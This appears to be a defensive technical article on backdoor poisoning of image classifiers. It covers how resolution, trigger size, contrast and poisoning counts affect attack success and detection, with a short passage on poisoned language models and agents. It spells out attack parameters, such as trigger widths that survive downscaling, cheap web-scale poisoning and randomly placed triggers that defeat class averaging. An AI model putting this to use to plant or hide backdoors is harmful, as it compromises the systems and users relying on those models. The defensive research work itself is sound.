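# How image resolution and trigger size affect backdoor detection in large vision datasets

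## What a backdoor is and how trigger size and resolution are measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular mark, called the trigger. In computer vision, the model is often an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train classifiers on large collections of labelled images, many of them from unvetted sources. Anyone who can add altered images to such a collection may be able to plant a backdoor. The trained model classifies ordinary pictures about as accurately as one without a backdoor, so the usual accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

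Both "small" and "resolution" have more than one meaning in the literature on backdoors. This complicates the plausible and often-made assumption that higher image resolution makes backdoors harder to find because a small mark is easier to miss in a large picture.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The training set of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, contains 50,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker could pick 500 photographs of cars, dogs and ships, stamp a white 3×3 square in the corner of each and change their labels to "bird". These 500 poisoned images make up 1% of the training set, which is the poisoning rate. "Bird" is the target class, the one the attacker wants the model to predict.

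Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the labels. The 500 stamped pictures are labeled "bird" but show no birds, and the only thing they have in common is the square. The network therefore reduces its error by treating the square as evidence for "bird", strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. The other 49,500 photographs have no square, and the network classifies them as it would have without the stamped pictures. If somebody later puts the same square on a photograph of a truck, the model classifies it as a bird.

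Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this patch attack in *BadNets*, first on handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels. They copied a share of the training images, added a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom-right corner of each copy, gave the copies false labels and retrained a standard network. With the single pixel, they tested all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not classified as the attacker's chosen digit. They also added a sticker the size of a Post-it note to pictures of stop signs, and the resulting models classified more than 90% of those signs as speed limits. The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process, whereas much later work assumes an attacker who can only contribute data.

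Two numbers describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Papers differ on whether ASR includes test images that already belong to the target class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) leaves them out, while *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes them and notes that the difference is small when ASR is close to 100%. The difference matters more when ASR is low. With ten equally sized classes and target-class images included, an accurate model without a backdoor has an ASR of about 10%, even if the trigger has no effect. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports ASRs of around 10% for some small triggers on ten-class datasets, which most likely means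 that the model did not learn the backdoor.

The poisoning rate can also mislead, especially as datasets grow. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a face recogniser on roughly 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They needed only 57 images with a pair of sunglasses pasted on, about one in 10,000, to get an ASR above 90%. But the average person had about 470 images, so the 57 would make up around a tenth of a class that size. In *SCR*, a method for finding poisoned images, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the global poisoning rate from the rate within the target class, but they report both only for attacks that keep the labels correct.

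The gap between the two rates depends on the number of classes. In the running example, the "bird" class has 5,500 images after poisoning, 9% of them poisoned. At the same 1% global rate in a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, the relabelled images would outnumber the target class's original images ten to one. A defender needs to know which of these situations a reported rate of 1% describes.

### Labels and trigger shapes

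Relabelling poisoned images makes them easier to find. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They sorted the images by loss, a measure of how badly the classifier's prediction fits the given label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This method doesn't require detecting the trigger itself, since a dog labelled "bird" is mislabelled whether the trigger covers nine pixels or one.

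An attacker can avoid the mismatch by stamping only pictures that belong to the target class and leaving their labels alone. This alone mostly fails. Even at 25% poisoning, Tsipras and colleagues got more than 50% ASR for just one class. The network can already classify the bird from its ordinary features, so it has little need to learn to rely on the square. The researchers overcame this by slightly altering the pictures to make the content harder for a network to classify, while a person would still agree with the label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call attacks with wrong labels dirty-label and those with correct labels clean-label. A defender can't find a clean-label attack by looking for wrong labels, and has to examine the pictures themselves or their effect on a model.

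Triggers also differ in how they spread over the image. The white square is a patch trigger, confined to one small connected area. A blended trigger covers the whole picture. Chen and colleagues made theirs by mixing a second image k, such as a cartoon or random noise, into each photograph x:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α sets the strength. At α = 0.2 the photograph still supplies four-fifths of every pixel value.

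The sparse trigger falls between these and consists of a few changed pixels scattered over the image. In *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) changed 100 pixels of a 32×32 image, none by more than about 3% of the full brightness range. They then showed 20 people sets of five images and asked them to pick the altered one. The participants were right 23% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other attacks warp the image slightly or use a natural object as the trigger, and a pixel count describes those triggers poorly.

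### Three detection tasks

"Detection" covers three different jobs, and the defender holds different material in each.

A defender who searches a dataset for poisoned images has all the training data and can usually train a model on it. Yang and colleagues also give their defender a small set of trusted clean images (30 per class by default). Their defender does not know whether the dataset was poisoned, at what rate, with what trigger or for which target class. This defender can open every image at its full stored size, but the experiments in *SCR* use datasets whose stored images measure at most 64×64 pixels, so they do not show how well the method works on large photographs.

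Deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor is a different task, because the poisoned images may no longer be available. Popovic and colleagues describe a developer who receives one model from a third party and has a few clean images to test it with. The developer can run the model but not look inside it, and must decide whether it has a backdoor before anyone relies on it. TrojAI, a large US government research programme, started with this task and later put more weight on removing backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Some methods attempt trigger inversion, reconstructing the trigger by optimising over pixels. The number of values to optimise grows with input size, from 3,072 for a 32×32 colour image to 150,528 for a 224×224 one.

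Other model-level methods work without pixels. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no images and queries only the head, the last part of the network, which turns features (the numbers a network uses to represent an image internally) into class scores. The defender still tries to determine whether the model is backdoored and which class is the target, but the image's width and height do not directly affect the search.

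The remaining task is to flag triggered images while the model is in use, which *TED++* (2025) likens to a firewall. In *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, the defender has no training data and can only submit images and read the outputs, so any evidence must come from the current image. During an attack, that image contains the trigger, whereas someone inspecting only the model has to guess what the trigger might look like. Popovic and colleagues object that this check comes too late for safety-critical systems, because it finds an attack only after somebody has launched it.

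### Resolution and trigger size

Native resolution is the size of an image as stored in the dataset. Input resolution is its size when the model receives it, after any resizing, and can be much larger or smaller. Abad and colleagues enlarged images from 28, 32 and 64 pixels across to 64, 128 and 224, to suit networks that expect larger inputs. Enlarging a 32×32 photograph to 128×128 gives it sixteen times as many pixels but adds no detail, so results on such images are weak evidence about photographs with a high native resolution.

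Large photographs usually have to be shrunk. When a 1024×1024 image is shrunk to 224×224, each new pixel stands for about 21 old ones, so a white 3×3 square in the original now fills less than half a pixel. If the resizing method averages neighbouring pixels, the square becomes one slightly paler pixel or a fainter smudge across several. A 3×3 square added after shrinking is a much bigger trigger, and papers do not always make clear whether they added the square before or after.

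The simplest measure of trigger size is the pixel count. Relative trigger size is the share of the image's area that the trigger covers, so a trigger with a fixed pixel count becomes relatively smaller as resolution increases. The nine pixels of the 3×3 patch cover 0.88% of a 32×32 image, 0.018% of a 224×224 image and 0.00086% of a 1024×1024 image. To cover 0.88% of the larger images, the patch would have to grow to 21×21 pixels at 224×224 and 96×96 pixels at 1024×1024.

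A trigger size given as a percentage can be ambiguous, because it may refer to the image's width and height or to its area. Abad and colleagues set their patches at 4, 6 and 8% of the image's width and height. A patch with 8% of the width and height covers 0.64% of the area, while one that covers 8% of the area is more than a quarter as wide as the image. Their table of earlier attacks gives pixel counts for some papers and percentages for others. In the road-sign experiments in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues scaled the sticker to the sign, so its share of the whole picture varied between images.

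The third measure is contrast, which is how far the trigger changes the pixels it touches. Tsipras and colleagues used one 3×3 pattern at strengths of 16, 32, 64 and 255, where 255 is the maximum. The weakest version is far harder to see, even though its pixel count and relative size are the same. The change also depends on the background. Abad and colleagues found that white squares in the corners of handwritten digit images worked as triggers, while black ones mostly did not because the corners were already black.

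The triggers that Gao and colleagues compared show how much the three measures can diverge. Contrast here is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the area shares are calculated from the pixel counts.

| Trigger | Image size | Pixels changed | Share of area | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 32×32 | 9 | 0.88% | 0.81 |
| Sparse | 32×32 | 100 | 9.8% | 0.03 |
| Blended | 32×32 | 1,020 | 99.6% | 0.19 |
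| Patch | 128×128 | 400 | 2.4% | 0.92 |
| Sparse | 128×128 | 1,600 | 9.8% | 0.03 |
| Blended | 128×128 | 16,384 | 100% | 0.20 |

At both image sizes, the patch has the fewest pixels of any trigger in the table but the highest contrast. If a detector does better or worse on the larger images, resolution is only one possible reason, because trigger coverage and image content also changed. The patch's share of the image area nearly tripled while the sparse trigger's stayed the same, and the pictures changed from CIFAR-10 objects to faces.

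Some papers combine pixel count and contrast in one measure, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) used a trigger of four random pixels with a norm of 0.6, and found that a faint chessboard over the whole image could work with a lower norm. The chessboard would then count as the smaller trigger, even though it alters half of all pixels.

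Higher resolution can therefore change a defender's task in several ways. Going from 32×32 to 1024×1024 while keeping a 3×3 square trigger divides the trigger's relative size by 1,024. If the attacker enlarges the square to match, its relative size stays the same, but it grows from nine pixels to 9,216. A pattern dispersed over the whole image gains pixels automatically, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) argue from a mathematical analysis in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* that such a trigger becomes more effective as resolution rises. A patch can also become too small for the model to learn, in which case the defender has nothing to find. The question for each detection method is which of these quantities makes detection harder: native resolution, input resolution, pixel count, relative size, contrast or the number of poisoned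 images.

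## Deciding how small a trigger to look for

A defender only needs to find triggers that a model can learn. If a mark is too small or faint to influence training, the images that carry it are at worst mislabelled, and missing them does little harm. Knowing the smallest trigger size a model can learn would therefore save a lot of searching. Published experiments put this size anywhere from a single pixel to almost a tenth of the image's width, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers trained their models.

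### Squares of 4 to 8% of image width

Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored classifiers to find out which properties of a trigger matter most. Most used a plain square trigger, 4, 6 or 8% as wide and high as the image, in up to three colours and at five positions. The poisoning rate was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2%. All four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) were pretrained. In three of them, the researchers trained only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor this way, with an ASR near 0%, so they retrained its last few layers instead.

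Trigger size had a large effect on ASR. With a black square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 images and 1% poisoning, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the square grew from 6 to 8% of the image width. GoogLeNet's rose from about 10% to over 80% in a similar test. Quadrupling the square's area (from 4 to 8% of the width) generally raised ASR more than quadrupling the poisoning rate.

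However, these numbers don't establish a threshold at 8%, because GoogLeNet reached almost 90% ASR with a white 4% square at only 0.5% poisoning (250 images), while a black square of the same size in a different corner stayed at 10%. On CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits, squares in the middle of the image mostly failed below 8%, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the middle was the only position that worked reliably. Corner squares there usually had an ASR of around 0%, and even a green 8% square got no higher than 40%. Abad and colleagues suggest that this is because objects in TinyImageNet are less often centred, but they did not test this explanation.

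Covering more of the image did not help when the change was faint. At 2% poisoning, two attacks that alter the whole image almost invisibly reached at most 90% and 59% ASR, compared with 99% for the square. At 0.5% poisoning, they reached at most 50% and 12%.

It is unclear whether resolution caused the TinyImageNet failures. Those inputs were the largest, at 224×224, but the researchers had enlarged them from 64×64, which added no detail. TinyImageNet also has different content from CIFAR-10 and twenty times as many classes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of resolution. The literature still lacks a controlled experiment that varies only native resolution.

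### Triggers of one to nine pixels

*TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2020 and presented at EuroS&P in 2022) tested backdoor attacks with the trigger shrunk to a single opaque pixel, which is 0.1% of the area of a 32×32 image. Seven attacks still reached attack success rates between 77.7% and 100%, and the simple patch attack from *BadNets* reached 95.1%.

Pang and colleagues also tested a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 224×224, where an opaque 3×3 square gave the simple attack an ASR of 90.0%. That square covers 0.018% of the image, about a ninth of the relative size of Abad and colleagues' smallest trigger. Contrast limited the attack more than size did. With a larger 7×7 square that was 80% transparent, ASR fell to 11.4%, about chance for ten classes. At the same transparency, a 3×3 square on CIFAR-10 reached 72.4%. The larger images therefore required a stronger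 trigger, but not necessarily one that covered the same share of the image.

The trigger's shape also affected ASR, which was 97.6% for nine pixels at random positions and 72.4% for nine pixels in a square. A defender who searches only for compact patches may therefore miss the triggers that are easiest to learn at a given pixel count.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) added black squares of one to four pixels a side to chest radiographs from a collection of 112,120, and trained a network to recognise 14 diseases. They reported an ASR of 100% for the single pixel, but this result is weaker than it looks because they poisoned 40% of the training images and reported the highest score from any epoch (one pass through the training data). They also counted an attack as successful when the model gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6, and the untampered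 control model already scored 57% by that measure.

The smallest triggers were also unreliable when judged by how well the model still recognised the true diseases in triggered images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. With the one-pixel trigger, the highest score in any epoch was 0.82, the same as for clean images, so at some point in training the pixel had almost no effect on the diagnoses. With a 3×3 square, the highest score was 0.70. Nwadike and colleagues don't give the input resolution, so the size of these triggers relative to the image is unknown.

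| Experiment | Input size | Trigger | Share of area | Training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues, ResNet | 128×128, enlarged | Black square, 8% of width | 0.64% | Most layers frozen, 1% poisoned | Over 90% |
| Abad and colleagues, GoogLeNet | 128×128, enlarged | White square, 4% of width | 0.16% | Most layers frozen, 0.5% poisoned | Almost 90% |
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | One pixel | 0.10% | Attacker trains the model | 95.1% |
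| Pang and colleagues, ImageNet subset | 224×224 | 3×3 square | 0.018% | Attacker trains the model | 90.0% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Not stated | One pixel | Unknown | 40% poisoned | Up to 100% |

Differences in training could explain most of the spread. A network with frozen layers can only use a trigger that already changes its features, and a few odd pixels may barely change them. If all the weights can change, the network can learn to detect those pixels. Abad and colleagues concluded that backdoors are easier to plant when a model is trained from scratch.

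The smallest trigger worth looking for also depends on how much control the attacker has over training. Pang and colleagues let the attacker decide how to mix clean and triggered images. The simple attack reached an ASR of 72.4% when every batch (the small group of images that the network processes before each update) contained a fixed share of triggered images, but only 59.3% when the same share was mixed into the dataset as a whole. An attacker who can only contribute images to somebody else's dataset is limited to the second method. The one-pixel results are therefore most relevant to a defender who receives a finished model from an untrusted source. For someone screening a dataset before training their own model, one pixel is a cautious lower bound on trigger size.

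### Why larger and more visible triggers are learned faster

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how quickly a model picks up a backdoor as the poisoned images gain influence. They chose the model's weights w to minimise

L(clean images, w) + β · L(poisoned images, w) + λ · Ω(w)

where L is the loss and Ω penalises complicated models. At β = 0 the poisoned images have no influence, and at β = 1 they count fully. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against β. If it falls steeply near β = 0, even a slight influence from the poisoned images is enough to plant the backdoor.

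The curves fell faster when the researchers enlarged the patch, from 3×3 to 6×6 on digits and from 8×8 to 16×16 on CIFAR-10, or made a whole-image trigger more visible. A large λ, which keeps the model simple, slowed the learning.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, so a trigger δ changes the score by w·δ, which can't exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖. To push an image over the decision boundary by a margin m, ‖w‖ must be at least m/‖δ‖. For a greyscale square k pixels wide with contrast c, the L2 norm ‖δ‖ is kc. Doubling either the width or the contrast therefore halves the minimum ‖w‖, which makes the trigger easier to learn because the penalty λ pushes training towards small weights. The width of the image does not appear in this formula, but it can still matter in practice because many networks average their features over all positions before classifying,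 which dilutes the response to a small patch in a large image.

The patch-size experiments used only simple classifiers on two-class problems. For deep networks, Cinà and colleagues varied other factors on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With 5% of the training data poisoned and ten epochs of training, the triggers worked on 42% of test images with ResNet-18 and 72% with the larger ResNet-50. After 50 epochs, the figures were 53% and 81%. A minimum trigger size measured with a small, briefly trained network could therefore be too high for a bigger one.

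More recent work has found that a stronger trigger does not always make a stronger attack. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the trigger at test time fixed and varied its strength α in the training images. In their simplest model, the classifier's response to the trigger follows

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The response rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines. Once the training trigger is very strong, the classifier gets the poisoned images right with little effort, and there is no more error to push it towards the trigger. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2 corner trigger showed the same rise and fall.

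Flynn and colleagues also found that a trigger works best where clean images vary least, since those pixels are otherwise of little use in classification. This is consistent with white squares working well in the corners of the digit images, which are always black. A defender whose images have uniform borders or backgrounds has reason to look for smaller triggers there.

An attack can also do the most damage at an intermediate trigger size. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which concerns models that group images without labels, images with a 50×50 trigger patch reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 73.3%, while 40×40 and 60×60 patches reduced it to 82.9% and 79.4%. How large a trigger has to be also depends on the attacker's goal. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) tested models that locate objects described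 in words. At the smallest trigger scale tested, 0.05, the best attack caused objects to be misclassified 75% of the time, while all three attacks made objects disappear every time.

### What resizing, cropping and tiling do to a small mark

These limits apply to the image as it reaches the model, but a defender who searches a dataset sees the stored image. When a photograph is shrunk from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, each new pixel replaces 20.9 old ones. If the resizing method averages them, a 3×3 patch that falls entirely inside one new pixel keeps 9/20.9, or 43%, of its contrast.

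That is close to the best case. The whole patch falls inside a single new pixel in only about one in seven positions, although it always does when flush with a corner of the image. If the patch straddles four new pixels equally, each keeps 11% of the contrast. A square must be at least 5 pixels wide to leave one new pixel at full contrast, and a 9-pixel square does so in any position. The table gives the highest contrast that remains in any one pixel after shrinking a 1024×1024 photograph with a square in its corner.

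| Input size | Old pixels per new pixel | 1×1 square | 3×3 square | 5×5 square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 256 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| 224×224 | 20.9 | 4.8% | 43% | 100% |
| 448×448 | 5.2 | 19% | 100% | 100% |

The effect of resizing depends on the method. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one old pixel for each new one and discards the rest. A 3×3 patch at a random position then has a 43% chance of leaving a mark at full contrast, and otherwise vanishes. Image-scaling attacks exploit this dependence.

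The 224×224 results of Pang and colleagues help indicate whether a model could learn what remains of a trigger after shrinking. Their opaque 3×3 square had an L2 norm of 3c and worked, while their transparent 7×7 square had a norm of 1.4c and failed with the simple attack. A stored 3×3 patch that shrinks to one pixel at 43% contrast has a norm of 0.43c, well below that of the trigger that failed. The stored square would have to be about 14 pixels wide to match the opaque square's norm. One of their stronger attacks succeeded with the transparent square, but it allowed the attacker to optimise the trigger and the model together.

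For a 1024×1024 dataset and a 224×224 model, this suggests prioritizing marks at least about 14 pixels wide and extending the search down to 5 pixels as a safety margin. This estimate extrapolates from a few attacks on ten classes and assumes the training software shrinks the whole photograph in one step.

Preprocessing often removes a trigger placed in the corner of a photograph. A common procedure shrinks a photograph of, say, 1,024 pixels a side to 256 and keeps the central 224. This discards a border equal to 64 pixels of the original on every side, along with any trigger inside that border. During training, many developers instead cut out random regions and resize each to the input size. These crops often exclude a corner patch, and the network then trains on a wrongly labeled image that contains no trigger. But a crop 512 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of only 2.3, so a 3×3 patch inside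 it can keep its full contrast.

Cropping also changes the apparent size of the trigger. In *DETOUR* (2026), an object detector with 640×640 inputs responded poorly to trigger sizes absent from its training data. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed more generally that the trigger in the training data need not match the one used later.

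Vision transformers, a widely used type of network, divide the input into square blocks, often 16×16 pixels, and turn each block into a list of numbers called a token. A 3×3 mark inside one block changes 9 of its 256 pixels, or 3.5%, however large the image is. But the number of tokens grows with input resolution, from 196 for a 224×224 input to 4,096 for a 1024×1024 input, so the token with the mark has to influence the result among many more.

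Some recent vision-language models cut a large image into tiles and process each tile at the model's normal input size. Suppose such a model resizes a 1024×1024 photograph to 896×896 and cuts it into four tiles of 448×448. The photograph shrinks by a factor of 1.14, and a 3×3 mark reaches the model at full contrast. Shrinking the photograph to 224×224 would have removed most of the mark. A minimum trigger size worked out for an older classifier could therefore be too large for a model that uses tiles.

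This arithmetic doesn't show how often an attack would succeed. Measurements on vision-language models have used larger triggers. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), triggers from 15×15 to 30×30 pixels all worked at every position tested, which suggests that the lower limit for that model is below 15×15 pixels.

### How many poisoned images an attack needs

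Small triggers worry defenders more because an attack can succeed with triggers in only a tiny part of the dataset. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-style models, which learn to give matching images and captions similar features, on three million captioned images from the internet. They put a patch (16×16 pixels in their illustration) in the upper left corner of the poisoned images. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the dataset, the attack succeeded about half the time. The models trained on batches of 1,024 images, so on average only one batch in ten contained a poisoned image.

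*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) quotes an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web-scale dataset costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

It is less clear whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned images or a certain share. If the number matters, larger datasets offer no protection, and the poisoned share a defender has to find shrinks as the dataset grows. The best evidence that the number matters comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though they made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

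*SilentCall* (2026) tested this more directly by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs of a language-model agent. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, whatever their share of the data. Working backdoors were common in runs with about 1,000 or more poisoned examples.

Something similar may happen with images, because a clean picture without the trigger gives the network little evidence about what the trigger means. Adding more clean pictures should therefore do little to weaken the association between the trigger and its label. This is less likely to hold for a trigger that resembles ordinary image content, such as a small white square. A larger collection contains more correctly labeled pictures that happen to include white squares, and these weaken the backdoor.

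There is less evidence for images, and it doesn't fully agree with the language-model results. Carlini and Terzis also tried to get one particular picture misclassified, which requires no trigger and far fewer poisoned images than a backdoor. Three poisoned images among three million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Neither the number of poisoned images nor their share would predict this drop on its own, because the number rose and the share stayed the same. But the two datasets had different contents, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the number or the share matters.

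A defender can more safely assume that an attacker will poison a fixed number of images, in the hundreds, regardless of the dataset's size. Three hundred poisoned images would be 0.6% of a dataset the size of CIFAR-10's training set, but 0.00003% of a dataset of a billion images. Testing a detector at poisoning rates of 1% or more does not establish that it can find 300 poisoned images in a billion.

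## Searching the pixels directly

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to search the images for a small mark that recurs more often than chance would explain. This requires no trained model. In a large image, a tiny mark could be almost anywhere. This does little to hinder the search for a patch in a fixed position, but it makes scattered pixels somewhat harder to find.

### Counting the candidates

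A 3×3 patch has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions in a 32×32 image and 222 × 222 = 49,284 in a 224×224 image. The larger image has 49 times as many pixels and about 55 times as many positions, so the number of positions grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

An attacker has far more choices if the trigger pixels can be scattered. There are about N⁹/9! ways to pick nine pixels out of N, which is roughly 2⁷¹ for the smaller image and 2¹²² for the larger one. The exponent in N⁹ is the number of trigger pixels, so an image with 49 times as many pixels has about 49⁹ times as many possible sets, a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

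No computer could list all these sets, but a search doesn't have to. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues point out in *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009) that the highest-scoring set of K pixels consists of the K highest-scoring pixels, so sorting the pixels is enough. Searching for a patch of unknown size is also feasible. A 224×224 image contains about 635 million rectangles, but the algorithm in *Identifying the Support of Rectangular Signals in Gaussian Noise* (2017) searches only a representative selection of them, in time that grows slightly faster than the number of pixels. The main drawback of a larger search is that more of the candidates resemble a trigger by chance.

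### What it costs to test every position

Suppose the defender gives each candidate a score that, without a trigger, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score over all candidates is called a scan statistic. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes it as the standard tool for finding a signal at an unknown location. With M candidates and no trigger, the highest score averages at most √(2 ln M), so a trigger has to score above roughly that level to stand out.

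| Image size | Positions of a 3×3 patch | Threshold | Sets of nine pixels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 900 | 3.7 | 2⁷¹ | 10 |
| 224×224 | 49,284 | 4.6 | 2¹²² | 13 |
| 1024×1024 | 1,044,484 | 5.3 | 2¹⁶² | 15 |

Increasing the image size from 32×32 to 224×224 raises the threshold for the patch by less than one standard deviation. A defender who wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm has to raise these thresholds by as much as 0.2. The thresholds for sets of nine pixels are too high because the sets overlap heavily. Calculating them from the nine highest chance scores instead gives about 8 and 11 for the two smaller images.

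Sharpnack and Arias-Castro (2014), in *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives*, derived a more exact threshold for rectangles. For a square h pixels wide in an image n pixels wide, its main term is √(4 ln(n/h)), which depends only on the ratio of the two widths. If an attacker enlarges the patch in proportion to the image, this term stays the same, while the patch's score rises because more pixels contribute to it. Their proof doesn't cover patches as small as 3×3. According to *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics* (2010), the penalty for trying many window sizes when the patch's size is unknown becomes negligible in large samples if each size has a suitable threshold.

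### Averaging the images of a class

A single photograph violates the assumption behind these thresholds because it contains many small real marks, such as eyes, buttons and reflections. These marks rarely appear in the same place across a thousand pictures, but a trigger at a fixed position always does. Averaging all the images that share a label therefore blurs their ordinary content and leaves the trigger in place.

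Take a class of 1,300 images, about the size of a typical class in ImageNet, in which 50 images carry the trigger. Suppose the trigger changes each of its pixels by two standard deviations of that pixel's normal variation between images. A white mark on medium grey has about this contrast if brightness varies by a quarter of the full range. With contrast c, m poisoned images and n images in the class, the score of one trigger pixel in the class average is

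z = c · m / √n = 2 × 50 / √1,300 ≈ 2.8

A single pixel with a score of 2.8 doesn't stand out among 50,176 pixels. But if the nine pixels of a patch vary independently, pooling them multiplies the score by √9, to 8.3, well above the threshold of 4.6. The defender doesn't know the target class either, and testing every position in 1,000 classes raises the threshold to about 6, which is still below the patch's score.

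By the same formula, the patch's expected score reaches the threshold for one class at 22 poisoned images when the resolution is 32×32, 28 when it is 224×224 and 32 when it is 1024×1024. The largest images have 1,024 times as many pixels as the smallest, but the attacker can hide only about ten more poisoned images at that resolution.

The size of the dataset matters more than the size of the image. With a hundred times as many images in the class, the attacker can hide ten times as many poisoned ones. With 300 poisoned images, the patch's score would stay above the threshold of 4.6 until the class exceeded about 150,000 images. Grouping by label is essential, since averaging 50 poisoned images with the rest of a 1.3-million-image dataset would give the patch a score of only 0.26. Grouping also works against clean-label attacks, which concentrate the trigger in the target class. Captioned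 images from the web have no fixed classes, so the defender would have to group them another way, for example by words in the captions.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, however. If the nine pixels have an average correlation of 0.9, pooling raises the score only from 2.8 to 2.9. The defender can instead compare each pixel with its neighbour. In clean images, the difference between two such pixels has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 0.45, so a single pair of pixels across the trigger's edge scores 6.2 in the class average. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, a review of methods for finding faint signals in many measurements, Donoho and Jin (2014) point out more generally that correlated noise can help detection if the data are transformed properly.

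Classes also differ for reasons unrelated to a trigger. Pictures of birds have more sky at the top than pictures of dogs, which gives many clean pixels a high score. Donoho and Jin describe a similar problem in genetics, where researchers compare the average activity of each gene in two groups of samples. The scores often don't follow the theoretical distribution, so they rescale the scores by their observed mean and standard deviation. A defender could do the same with pixels. Comparing neighbouring pixels also helps, because sky changes the average picture gradually, while the trigger in the example adds a sharp-edged square about five grey levels brighter, on a scale of 255.

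### Scattered, moving and combined triggers

When a defender checks each pixel of the class average separately, nine scattered pixels at fixed positions are as visible as nine pixels in a square patch. Comparing each pixel with its neighbours may reveal the scattered ones more easily, because background surrounds each of them. The patch is easier to find only when the defender pools pixels. With independent noise at 224×224, a scattered pixel needs 84 poisoned images to exceed the threshold, while the pooled patch needs 28.

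If no single pixel stands out, the defender can still check whether too many pixels score moderately high. For rare signals of two or three standard deviations, like these, Donoho and Jin recommend a test called higher criticism, which compares the number of scores above each of many cut-offs with the number expected by chance. In a 32×32 image, about one clean pixel scores above 3.1 by chance, and the nine trigger pixels, which score 2.8 on average, add about three more. That is close to the alarm threshold from Donoho and Jin's simulations. In a 224×224 image, about 49 clean pixels score above 3.1, give or take seven, so three more make no noticeable difference, and higher resolution therefore makes weak, scattered triggers harder to find with this test.

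A better statistical test is unlikely to remove this limit. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, showed that, for large samples and many kinds of noise besides normal noise, higher criticism detects sparse signals whenever any test can. Their result applies to scattered signals with no known arrangement, so a defender who can guess the trigger's shape may still do better.

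Averaging fails when the trigger's position varies between images. If the attacker places a 3×3 patch at a random position in each of the 50 images, each pixel is changed in only 0.009 images on average. The class average is then almost unchanged, but a network that recognises a pattern wherever it occurs can still learn the trigger.

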